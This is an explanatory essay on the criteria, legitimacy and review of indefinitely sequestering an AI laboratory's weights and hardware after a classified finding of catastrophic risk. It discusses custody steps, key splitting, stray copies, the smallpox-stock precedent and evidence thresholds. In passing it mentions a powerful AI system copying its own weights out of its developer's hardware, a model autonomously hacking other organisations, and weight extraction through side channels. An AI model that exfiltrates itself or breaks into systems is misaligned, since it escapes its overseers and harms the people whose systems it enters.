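# Indefinite sequestration of AI research data and hardware after a classified finding of catastrophic risk: criteria, legitimacy and review

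## What sequestration means and when it would be considered

Sequestration of an AI research programme means taking its data and computing hardware out of use and holding them in guarded custody, without destroying them. The custodian is the body that holds the material and controls access to it. Unlike most proposals for slowing or stopping work on AI, sequestration takes what developers have built out of their possession. It suits cases where somebody in authority has concluded that the material itself is dangerous, whoever is using it, but does not want to lose it permanently.

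Sequestration is harder to judge when it is indefinite and rests on a classified finding. An indefinite order has no fixed end date, so the government cannot tell the laboratory when it will get its work and machines back. A classified finding is an official conclusion whose content or evidence only people with security clearance and a need to know may lawfully see, so the government will not say publicly why it took them. The finding here would be one of catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of mass death, of the lasting loss of vital systems such as electricity or payments, or of humans losing control over AI.

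### What would go into custody

A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. Training adjusts the weights over weeks or months, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. An early checkpoint is usually weaker than the finished model, but anyone who has it can continue training it, so a sequestration order that covered only the final version would leave much of the work available.

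The programme's data also include the training data (the text, images and other records from which the model learned), the code that ran the training, and the experimental results, which are easy to overlook but record what the laboratory tried and what worked. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI. Their paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the security of model weights and of algorithmic secrets as separate research problems. They are right to separate them, because a thief who has the current model's weights does not necessarily have the methods for building the next one.

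The hardware comprises accelerators (the specialised chips used to train and run AI models), storage, and the network equipment that lets thousands of accelerators work on one job. Storage counts as part of both the hardware and the data, because it holds the data. Accelerators hold nothing of the model once wiped and could do harmless work elsewhere, so the case for sequestering them must be that somebody would otherwise use them to run or rebuild the model. An order that covers both data and hardware therefore needs two justifications, and evidence for one may do little to support the other.

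### Measures that resemble it

Pausing training stops a model from getting stronger but leaves every existing copy in place. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes letting even junior technical staff halt a training run and requiring more senior approval for longer pauses. The checkpoints stay on the project's own machines throughout.

Suspending public access stops customers from using a model, but the developer keeps it. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone after a US export-control order (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*).

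Classifying results restricts who may read about the work but does not restrict the work itself. President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. A company whose model goes through that process still owns the model and may keep training it.

When a state confiscates AI hardware for its own use, the machines keep running under state control. Hastings-Woodhouse examines a scenario in which the US government centralises the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas) in a single state-run project. She suggests that the government might be able to monopolise the necessary computing power through the Defense Production Act, which lets the President control the distribution of key supplies and compel firms to accept national defence contracts.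 She adds that the feasibility of this is contested, especially without Congress or the courts.

A laboratory would destroy its model by erasing every checkpoint and backup and then shredding the drives. If the finding later proved wrong, the work would be gone, and nobody could examine the model again to discover the mistake. Sequestration preserves the model for later examination, but leaves it at risk of theft.

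Confiscation is the closest of these measures to sequestration. A custodian who holds both the weights and the accelerators has everything needed to run the model, and a government that has just learned how powerful the model is will have reasons to run it. "Out of use" has to bind the custodian as well as the laboratory, or the order amounts to confiscation.

Officials would consider sequestration when a finding concerns harm that could occur before any customer uses the model. Hastings-Woodhouse describes several ways this could happen. Thieves could take the weights of a model that a developer uses only internally, or the developer's own staff could misuse it. A sufficiently powerful system might copy its weights out of the company's hardware before training has finished. Closing the public service prevents none of these, and a pause leaves existing copies exposed. Officials still have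 no case for sequestration until they have determined whether a milder restriction, tighter than these two, would be enough.

### Indefinite is not permanent

An indefinite order has no end date but can be lifted once a condition is met, unlike a permanent order, which is meant never to end. Barnett and Scher describe a global measure of this kind, a moratorium on frontier AI that lasts until the field has justified confidence that work can resume without catastrophic risk. They think this could take decades of research. Hastings-Woodhouse's scheme sets a more concrete condition. Before the project's board lets training resume, technical teams must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe in a given setting.

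The distinction is easily lost in practice. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. If an order made release depend on such a case, the material could stay locked for as long as the science fell short, even if no official had decided to keep it permanently. Material can also stay locked because nobody has the duty to check whether the condition has been met, which is harder to excuse.

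### What makes a finding classified

In the United States, the general rules for classifying information come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). As signed, it allows information to be classified only if an official with classifying authority makes the decision; the government owns, produces or controls the information; the subject falls within a listed category; and the official can identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. A finding about a dangerous model could fall under the categories for scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the capabilities or vulnerabilities of systems, or weapons of mass destruction. The highest level, Top Secret, is for information whose disclosure could cause "exceptionally grave damage".

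Under the condition about government ownership or control, officials can classify a federal evaluation of a private model because it is government information. The laboratory's own weights and code, made with private money, are not obviously government information, at least until a federal custodian takes control of them. Classification rules could therefore bar a laboratory from reading the reasons for an order without stopping it from publishing the weights and code. Preventing publication would require some other legal power.

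The 2009 order also forbids officials to classify information in order to hide error or illegality, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. The ban on restraining competition is relevant because sequestering one laboratory's work helps its competitors. Officials must not classify information when there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, but under the order this rule creates no right that a court could review.

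Under the order, "no information may remain classified indefinitely". An official who cannot settle on an earlier date or event marks the information for release after 10 years, or up to 25 if its sensitivity requires it. Exceptions include key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, which a finding about AI and biological weapons might well contain. Where no exception applies, the reasons for sequestering a laboratory's material could become public while the material is still sequestered.

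Reading a classified finding requires both a clearance and an official duty for which the reader needs the information, according to a briefing pamphlet for cleared US staff posted on the document archive The Black Vault. Whoever holds the document is responsible for checking that need. The engineers who know a model best may have neither. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, raises this problem about the new classified benchmark, noting that companies will presumably learn how their own models score but developers without clearance might not.

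### Why a government might keep it secret

Publishing the research could teach others how to cause the harm it describes. A full account of how a model broke into a computer system, for example, is also a set of instructions for breaking into it. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) relays an Associated Press report that Anthropic's Mythos model found weaknesses in sensitive US government systems during a test. The outlet is partisan and the official behind the report is anonymous, so the episode is weak evidence of how dangerous the model was. It still illustrates the risk of publication, because a list of such weaknesses is useful mainly to attackers until somebody repairs them.

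Publication could also reveal how the government found the danger. Hickok is otherwise critical of the secrecy, but grants that classifying the benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. A developer who knew the test questions could also tune a model to pass them.

A rival could also learn from publication that a capability is attainable and which laboratory has it. Barnett and Scher describe a world in which states restrain one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage. In that world, announcing that a particular laboratory had crossed a dangerous threshold would show rivals which laboratory to sabotage.

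These reasons justify different amounts of secrecy. A government could withhold technical details to avoid teaching others how to cause the harm, and withhold its methods to avoid exposing the test. It could still announce that a finding exists and roughly what kind of harm it concerns. Only the worry about rivals is a reason to hide the finding altogether, and sequestration would make that difficult, because staff, suppliers and customers would notice a laboratory losing all its machines. A government that wanted total secrecy would probably have to choose a less visible measure.

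### An invented case

Suppose that a laboratory has $1 billion of accelerators and 1 terabyte of weights, stored in 40 equal checkpoints of 25 gigabytes each. A secret government evaluation concludes that its model could cause catastrophic harm. Locking everything away would cost a total of $20 billion, and officials estimate the potential harm at $10 trillion. This case is invented, and its figures are round to keep the arithmetic easy.

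The weights are the most dangerous material to lose and by far the easiest to carry off, since they would fit on a pocket-sized drive, while the accelerators fill a building. The chips account for at most a twentieth of the total cost, so most of it must come from lost business, delayed research and years of guarding. The feared harm is 500 times the cost, but whether the order is worthwhile also depends on how likely the harm is and how much sequestration would reduce that likelihood. The evaluation concluded only that the model "could" cause the harm, without giving a probability.

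The policy question has three parts. Criteria concern what the evaluation would have to show, and how firmly, to justify spending $20 billion and rule out milder measures. Legitimacy concerns who may lawfully give the order, and why the laboratory and the public should accept it when they cannot read the reasons for it. Review covers how the laboratory could contest the finding, who would re-examine it, and what would end the order.

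The criteria for sequestration, the legitimacy of the order and its later review are best considered separately, because a good answer on one can hide a bad answer on another. The evaluators might be right about the model even though the official who signed the order had no power to sign it. Or the finding and the order might both be sound at the start, but the accelerators might still be in a warehouse ten years later, obsolete, because no one was responsible for the case.

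### What is known of real cases

No case of full sequestration had been publicly confirmed by the start of December 2026. A secret order could have been issued without public knowledge, although the closure of a large laboratory would be difficult to conceal. The public debate was still about lesser powers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, wanted the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Such a halt would leave the weights and chips with their owner.

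The voluntary measures companies took in 2026 were milder still. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after Claude broke into other organisations' systems, according to Wright's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (2026). Google held back its Gemini 4 Argon model from the general public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

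The most recent example is the closest to sequestration in how it handles knowledge. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* reports that OpenAI's research chief told staff not to put cryptography questions to the company's models, and that the company moved its internal research on breaking encryption to a "need to know" basis. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the research reportedly continues. The article also notes that any such restriction is limited because someone else may find the same flaw first.

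Classified risk assessment is further along than the sequestration of data and hardware. Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and directs agencies to share the classified assessments with developers "as appropriate". The scheme is formally voluntary, and the Federal Register text states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described a process that could influence how firms develop advanced AI, with many of its details confidential. By mid-October the administration had still not released its framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

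An agency can stop publishing for reasons other than classification. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's small AI testing centre has stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why its AI safety reports had stopped. Secret findings could explain this, but the centre has also gone without a permanent leader, lost staff and begun reporting informally to the White House, any of which could be the reason.

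## How data and hardware could be locked away, and how much protection that gives

A government that wanted to sequester a laboratory's work could take much of its procedure from a draft treaty on AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of AI training runs and bring nearly all AI chips into monitored sites. The team, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, admits that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. The scheme is less strict than sequestration, since owners keep their chips and may keep running existing models on them. But it sets rules that a sequestration order would also need, on who must list the chips, who may watch when they are moved and what happens when one breaks.

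### The steps of custody

The custodian first needs an inventory. For hardware, Scher and colleagues would require each state to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia accelerators that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would have 120 days to report the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips, and would update the register at least every 90 days. A frontier laboratory owns far more than 16 H100s, and its suppliers' sales records would provide most of the list.

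Data are harder to list than hardware because copies of the weights may be on the training cluster, on the servers that handle customer requests, in backups, or with a cloud provider or outside testers. For each file, the custodian would record a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, so that anyone could check years later that the file in custody is the one the laboratory handed over.

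Officials would have to freeze access before or when they ask for the inventory. Four months' notice is tolerable for chips, which are bulky and can be traced through invoices, but it would be useless for weights. A terabyte takes a little over five minutes to copy on a link of 25 gigabits per second, the speed above which the draft treaty treats separate machines as one cluster. Freezing access means cancelling staff credentials and cutting outside connections. It also means blocking deletion, so that a laboratory cannot erase the logs that show where copies went.

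The next step is the transfer to the custodian. Under the draft treaty, an owner must give 14 days' notice before moving chips, a technical body must approve the move, and inspectors may watch it. The same body can demand chain-of-custody records, which show who held each item at every stage. Large data centres would stay where they are. A custodian could treat a sequestered laboratory in the same way, sealing the building with the accelerators inside and removing only the drives.

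The custodian then encrypts the data, which makes the files unreadable without a key, and divides the key among several holders. Solid-state drives can lose data if left unpowered for long enough, so a long-term archive would need copies on tape or something equally durable. Someone would have to check them against the hashes from time to time.

Once the data have been removed, the custodian can switch off the accelerators and seal them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) treats this as a last resort for states that do not trust any method of monitoring chips in use. These states power down or disconnect the chips, and inspectors from rival states confirm that the hardware has no power. The main advantage is that inspectors do not need to know anything about what the chips were computing. The drawback is the loss of all the useful work the chips would otherwise have done.

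Inspections continue as long as the order is in force. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. They would also count a broken or surplus chip as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction. Without that rule, a dishonest custodian could write chips off as scrap and sell them.

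Locking away data and hardware would mostly need no new technology. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the readiness of dozens of measures, and describes its assessments as preliminary. Periodic inspection and continuous monitoring of data centres got the top grade, which means that no technical hurdle remains. Protecting model weights from theft got the middle grade, for measures that still need significant effort. Chips that report their own location got the lowest grade, for measures that have no working prototype.

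*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) has since pointed to the same weakness. It drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank what the field most needs. Hardware that protects weights while a model is running came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth. Several of its authors work for companies that sell AI security and could profit from the recommendations, although independent reviewers checked for such bias. If the ranking is right, a custodian in 2026 would have to rely on guards, locked rooms and ordinary encryption. Those may be enough for an archive in storage. The danger is greatest when a reviewer needs to run the model, because ordinary hardware then holds the weights in memory in readable form.

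### Dividing the key

If one person holds the key, that person can open the archive alone or lose the key for good. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that reduces both risks by splitting the key into shares. Rebuilding the key requires at least a set number of shares. In a three-of-five scheme, five people hold one share each, and any three of them together can open the archive.

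The method works because it takes three points to determine a parabola. Suppose the key is the number 7. The custodian chooses a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 2x + x², and gives each of five holders one point on it. The heights at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three holders can combine their points to work out the curve and find the 7. Two holders cannot, because many parabolas pass through their points, each crossing the axis at a different height. Real systems use very large numbers and remainder arithmetic to ensure that two holders' points reveal nothing about the key.

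Suppose that an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each holder, independently of the others, and needs at least three shares. There are ten ways to choose three holders out of five, so the chance of getting exactly three shares is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.113%. Adding the chances of getting four or five brings the total to about 0.12%. Suppose also that each holder has a 10% chance of losing a share. The data become unrecoverable if at least three shares are lost, and the same calculation puts the chance of that at about 0.86%.

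Changing the number of shares needed trades one risk against the other:

| Shares needed, out of five | Chance that an attacker opens the archive | Chance that nobody can ever open it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three of five shares is a sensible compromise when theft and loss are about equally bad, but after a finding of catastrophic risk, theft is worse. On these figures, requiring four shares is worthwhile if theft would do more than about 65 times as much damage as loss, and an authority that believes its finding may well think it would.

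The 0.12% risk of a three-of-five lock failing assumes that each share is exposed independently of the others. Five officials in one ministry answer to the same minister and probably use the same computer network, so a single event, such as an order from above or a breach of a shared system, could expose all five shares. A 1% chance of such an event would raise the risk of failure to about 1.1%. The holders should therefore sit in separate institutions that no one person commands.

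An indefinite order also gives an attacker more time to collect shares. If the 5% is a yearly risk and the attacker can keep stolen shares, each holder has a 40% chance of being compromised within ten years, and the lock has a 32% chance of failing. The holders can prevent stolen shares from accumulating by computing a fresh set for the same key every year and destroying the old set, because shares stolen in different years can't then be combined. This lowers the ten-year risk of the lock failing to about 1.2%, provided the holders do it every year.

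### Copies outside the archive

Divided keys protect only the copy in custody. Barnett argues that other copies are likely to exist because developers save checkpoints and run many instances of a frontier model's weights on different hardware during training, which leaves copies on a great many chips. The finished model is also small, with the weights of the leading open models taking up around one terabyte by his estimate.

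Tamper-proof logs of file transfers would help, but an attacker can sometimes extract weights without leaving a record in them, by using a side channel, meaning a physical trace such as a chip's power use. Barnett points out that the developer may also want to keep a copy and could extract the weights much more easily than an outsider. He thinks nobody has yet worked out how to delete weights in a way that others can verify.

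He is writing about deletion, but sequestration also requires proof that no other copy exists. A custodian can show what it holds, but not that it holds everything, without that proof. Barnett's minimum response to a dangerous model is to monitor what the developer runs on its chips and keep watching for weights leaving the premises. He accepts that the weights may have left before this monitoring began.

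His argument rests on how training and copying work, rather than on an experiment in which investigators tried to find every copy of a real model. He also wants governments to stop dangerous models from being trained at all, and the difficulty of containing them afterwards supports that position. One can reject that position and still accept that files are easy to copy. A rival state would want proof that no copies remain, whereas a government with power over its own laboratory might settle for logs, searches and sworn statements backed by the threat of prosecution. Some risk would remain, though it might be quite low if the laboratory had tight controls from the start.

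A single missed copy would still be serious. According to Barnett, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train, but a cluster of a few can run it. Whoever kept the copy could therefore run it without a data centre or anything else inspectors could easily spot.

### Methods that people remember or rediscover

Even if every file is seized, the staff still remember what they learned, including which approaches failed. Finding that out is often the expensive part of research. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and propose checking on researchers through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to tracking key researchers, but there are political and moral ones, since following people from job to job is much more intrusive than locking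 up their files. Barnett adds that researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate.

Other laboratories may also discover the same methods independently. Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and better algorithms reduce the number needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that this number falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, an equally able model would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years at the lowest rate and about 5 × 10²⁰ at the highest.

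Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running efficiently, take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations. Three years from now, at the slow rate of progress, those 16 chips would still need more than seven years to reproduce the locked model, while a company with 1,600 H100s could do it in about a month. At the fast rate, the 16 chips would need about eight hours.

The fast rate is not a reliable basis for planning. It implies a 216,000-fold gain in three years, and a rate measured over one period may not last. Besides computing operations, a newcomer also needs data and good engineers to copy a model. The slow rate, however, could overstate how long the protection lasts, because progress comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress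 at the slow rate of 3 times a year.

Such jumps are the best argument for locking up research records as well as weights. If a laboratory has found an improvement of that size and nobody else has, sequestering its notes could delay everyone else until someone rediscovers it. Nobody knows how long that would take. Late in 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Sequestering one American laboratory while its domestic rivals carried on would presumably gain less time, unless that laboratory was unusually far ahead. Barnett similarly expects that governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. An indefinite order could therefore stay in force for many years after it had stopped giving much protection.

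### What locking the hardware adds

The case for sealing accelerators is weaker because they are interchangeable. At the 2025 price, the $1 billion of chips in the invented case would be about 32,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in roughly five weeks on the same assumptions about efficiency. Sealing them stops the laboratory from retraining its model on those machines, but the laboratory could rent equivalent ones elsewhere. The order would therefore also have to forbid renting, and that ban would provide much of the protection. A thief who had the weights could still run the model on a few other processors.

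The draft treaty avoids this problem because it covers nearly every large cluster in the world. Once the coalition has gathered the chips into known sites, a state that wanted to break the rules would have few other chips to use, and other states could monitor or disable the ones it had. Seizing one laboratory's chips leaves the rest of the supply on the market.

Locking away hardware would give far more protection if a model could run only on particular chips, because a stolen copy would be useless while those chips stayed sealed. Barnett and colleagues list such models among the measures that would limit the spread of dangerous AI, but give them the lowest grade for readiness.

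For now, sealing the hardware has two benefits, both limited to the first weeks or months. It immediately interrupts any work in progress, and it gives investigators time to search the machines for stray copies and wipe them.

The cost of locking chips away grows over time. If chips lose 30% of their value each year, a rate assumed for this example, $1 billion of them is worth $700 million after one year, $490 million after two and about $168 million after five. The owner also loses the work the chips could have done, and would certainly ask for compensation. It is usually sensible to keep the drives and return the accelerators once inspectors have wiped and checked them. If officials still distrust the laboratory, they can let the chips run approved work under supervision, as the draft treaty would.

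### Keeping or destroying: the smallpox stocks

Sequestration also assumes that keeping dangerous material is better than destroying it. Governments have argued for more than four decades about whether to keep or destroy variola, the virus that causes smallpox. The disease killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*), and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated in 1980. Countries then destroyed their known stocks or sent them to two laboratories.

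The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian state research centre in the Novosibirsk region, still hold the smallpox virus. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) describes the controls. An international team inspects both sites every two years against a standard with 16 elements, and WHO publishes the results. Research with live virus may take place only in the two centres' maximum-containment laboratories, with WHO's permission. No other laboratory may hold more than 20% of the virus's genome.

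Successive inspections have found the smallpox stocks secure. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2000) reports visits by expert teams in 1999 and 2000, and WHO inspectors again found that both sites met international standards in 2023. This is encouraging evidence that two rival powers can accept outside inspection of something dangerous for decades. But the inspections cover only what is in the repositories. In 2014 somebody found 16 decades-old vials in a Maryland laboratory, and six of them contained live virus, including one strain new to science. WHO staff and other witnesses later watched the destruction of all the specimens.

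The official stocks of smallpox virus were due to be destroyed in 1993. According to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*, this was delayed because the United States and other developed countries said that research still needed the virus. A new deadline in 1999 was also missed. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, then authorised "temporary retention" until 2002 at the latest, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001). WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2003) records that the Assembly later authorised further temporary retention. In 2011 the Assembly reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed but postponed the matter for another three years. CPHI Online's *WHO Meeting Decides to Delay Smallpox Demolition* reports that 27 countries backed the American case for further vaccines and antiviral drugs.

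The Assembly had made destruction conditional on consensus about a date and the completion of crucial research, and both conditions were easy to leave unmet. The two countries with the virus were among those that wanted to keep it, and research can nearly always continue. In *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)*, People's Health Movement and its allies said that the number of approved projects should be falling towards zero, but that the opposite was happening. By 2024 the Assembly had stopped seeking a deadline and endorsed continued retention, with a review in 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

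Supporters of destruction argue that the virus could escape or be obtained by someone who would misuse it, and that scientists no longer need it. They have its full genome, and manufacturers can make vaccine without it. Asher notes that a WHO-commissioned review concluded in 2010 that the stocks served no essential public health purpose.

Supporters of keeping the smallpox virus reply that research on it has been useful. Tecovirimat, the first drug approved to treat smallpox, won US approval in 2018. That year, most of WHO's expert advisers thought antiviral work still needed live virus. Most also thought vaccine development did not, beyond studies already approved, and the advisers disagreed about whether work on diagnostic tests did.

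The other argument for retention is that destroying the official stocks might not rid the world of smallpox. The Maryland vials showed that forgotten samples exist. The Independent reported doubts about whether the United States and Russia could trust each other to destroy everything. Researchers have also built horsepox, a related virus, from scratch, and WHO's advisers took this as a sign that somebody could do the same with smallpox. If the virus can be rebuilt, destroying the stocks achieves less, but keeping them is also less necessary.

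The possibility of hidden copies is an even stronger reason to keep an archive for AI than for viruses, because copying a file is much easier than growing a virus. If a government erased its only copy of a dangerous model, a thief might be left with the last one, and defenders would have nothing to test countermeasures on. But a government that is confident it has found every copy has less reason to keep an archive that could be stolen.

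Smallpox becomes more dangerous as the vaccinated generations die out, so the decision whether to destroy it will matter at least as much in 2029 as it did in 1993. A locked model, by contrast, adds less to the world's danger each year as other laboratories build its equal, and it becomes less useful for research for the same reason. The choice between keeping and destroying the model therefore matters most in the first few years. After that, the government could probably erase the weights or hand them back without much consequence, unless nobody had caught up.

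## How strong the evidence should be

Sequestration gives the most protection in its first months, before other laboratories catch up, but officials also know least about the model then. They may have only one set of test results, a few days old, and a group of worried evaluators. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, call this kind of problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve faster than evidence about their risks emerges, so governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

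### The argument for acting early

The argument for sequestering a model on weak evidence has three premises: the harm would be vast and irreversible, sequestration can be reversed, and firm evidence may arrive too late. If all three are true, sequestering a safe model wastes money and time, but waiting too long to sequester a dangerous one could kill people, so officials should sequester first and investigate afterwards.

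Barnett and Scher go further and put the burden of proof on developers. They regard loss of control as the default result of building AI that far surpasses people, so anyone who agrees with them needs little evidence about any particular model. But their reasoning supports stopping every laboratory and gives no special reason to sequester one laboratory's work while the others continue.

The claim that the harm is vast and irreversible is true of some findings and not others. Deaths are irreversible. A cyberattack on a power grid could also kill people, but defenders can repair a flaw once they know about it, so the danger from any given list of flaws shrinks with time. (A model that keeps finding new ones is a different matter.)

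People may also disagree about how bad a harm is. Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, examine the idea that a regulator needs less certainty before acting when the possible damage is graver. They think this gives sensible results in easy cases, but point out that the regulator then needs a rule about whose view of the damage counts. The loss of a salmon species, for example, is severe to an environmental agency and minor to a construction company. Nearly everyone would agree about the severity of mass death, so the problem is smaller for findings about that than for findings about, say, a week without electronic payments.

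Sequestration is only partly reversible. A custodian can return the files, but by then the chips may have lost value, and staff and customers may have gone elsewhere. Somebody also has to decide to end it, and the long "temporary" retention of smallpox virus stocks shows how easily governments can put off such decisions. A three-week sequestration is almost fully reversible, but a five-year one might put the company out of business.

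The premise about waiting is strongest for weights, since a thief can copy them in minutes. But freezing access removes much of the urgency, and officials can then run more tests while the material stays where it is. Together, the three premises make a good case for a short hold based on weak evidence, but a much poorer one for an indefinite order, because the hold gives officials time to find out more.

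### A rule for weighing the stakes

Officials can compare the stakes with a simple rule. They should act if

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability that the finding is right, r is the share of the risk that the lock would remove, L is the harm and C is the cost of the order. The left side is the harm that the order can be expected to prevent. The cost is the same whether or not the finding is right.

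In the invented case, L is $10 trillion and C is $20 billion. If the lock would remove half the risk, r is 0.5, and acting on a correct finding would prevent $5 trillion of harm. Dividing $20 billion by $5 trillion gives a threshold of 0.4%, so officials should act if they think the finding has more than a 1 in 250 chance of being right. If r is only 0.05, because copies have escaped or rivals are close behind, the threshold is 4%.

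Because r falls over time, evidence that justified issuing an order may not justify keeping it. When officials reconsider the order, they should count only future costs, since money already spent can't be recovered.

L depends on how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe, which a finding about capability alone leaves out. Suppose the finding is right about what the model can do, but even without a lock there is only a one in ten chance that anybody would use it that way. The expected harm is then $1 trillion, and the thresholds rise to 4% and 40%.

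C is also easy to underestimate. If the custodian takes a model that finds security flaws, defenders can no longer use it. Laboratories that fear seizure may also stop volunteering their models for government tests, which would leave officials with less evidence next time.

### Why the evidence needs a minimum quality

One objection to the rule is that a large enough L justifies almost any order. If officials value the harm at $10 quadrillion, perhaps with human extinction in mind, the threshold with r at 0.5 falls to four chances in a million. Nobody can tell four in a million from forty in a million for an event that has never happened, so an official who wanted to close a laboratory could justify it just by describing a bad enough disaster.

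The same arithmetic can count against the order. Gathering the weights in one archive might make it easier for a hostile state to steal them, or the locked model might have helped to prevent some other catastrophe. Even a tiny chance of either matters when multiplied by $10 quadrillion. The answer therefore depends on small probabilities on both sides that are little better than guesses.

The best reply is to require evidence of a minimum quality, whatever the stakes. European Union law has such a requirement. In 2002 the EU's Court of First Instance rejected Pfizer's challenge to a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed. *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the court's case law, explains that the judges held that a preventive measure cannot rest on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", though they did not demand conclusive scientific proof of the danger. The authorities first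 had to assess how likely the harm was and how serious it would be.

Requiring a minimum quality of evidence is different from requiring a minimum probability of harm. Carter and Peterson distinguish how likely the damage is from how good the evidence for that likelihood is. A regulator might know for certain that one activity has a 0.3 chance of wiping out a species, and have only weak evidence that another has a 0.8 chance. It is not obvious which activity should be regulated more strictly. For sequestration, a 5% estimate from tests that others have repeated seems a better basis than a 20% estimate from one official's impression, because the true probability in the second case could easily be 1%.

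Under some modest technical assumptions, a regulator who ignores small differences in catastrophic risk will have inconsistent preferences. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves this for two versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should guard against grave dangers before the science is settled. For example, an official who thinks a 0.1 percentage point increase in risk is too small to matter could approve fifty relaxations of security one after another, each adding that much, yet refuse the same fifty as a package because together they add five points.

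The other version ignores any catastrophic risk below a fixed level. Stefánsson shows that a regulator who does this can no longer judge cases one at a time. Suppose the level is 0.4% and 20 laboratories each run an independent risk of 0.3%. Each laboratory passes, although the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5.8%. Some defenders of the principle accept these results and reject the conditions behind them. In practice, officials should add up the weak warnings from different laboratories before dismissing any of them.

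### False alarms

Even a good test produces many false alarms when what it tests for is rare. Suppose that 1% of advanced models are dangerous, and that an evaluation flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 models, it would flag 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about 15% of the 585 flagged models would be dangerous.

A second, independent evaluation of those 585 models with the same error rates would flag 81 of the dangerous ones and about 25 of the harmless ones. A model that both evaluations flag therefore has about a 77% chance of being dangerous.

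These results depend heavily on the starting figure, called the prior, which is the probability that officials would give before seeing any test:

| Prior | After one positive finding | After two independent ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 24% |
| 1% | 15% | 77% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% |

There is no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate the prior, and much of the disagreement about how to treat a finding is disagreement about what the prior should be. Barnett and Scher would set a high prior for any system approaching superhuman ability, while somebody who thinks such fears are exaggerated would set it below 0.1%. Both could accept the same test result and still reach opposite conclusions about whether to order sequestration.

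In the invented case, 15% is far above both thresholds, so under the rule officials would lock the model up after a single finding, even though such findings are wrong about five times in six. For each dangerous model, they would also lock up five or six harmless ones, at a cost of about $110 billion. With r at 0.5, they would act even before any test, because the prior of 1% already exceeds the 0.4% threshold. That result comes almost entirely from the assumed harm of $10 trillion, which is another reason to require a minimum standard of evidence.

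Requiring two positive findings misses 19 of the 100 dangerous models instead of 10. Officials can catch some of these by ordering a third test when the first two disagree. A model that one evaluation flags and another clears still has a 1.9% chance of being dangerous, nearly twice the prior.

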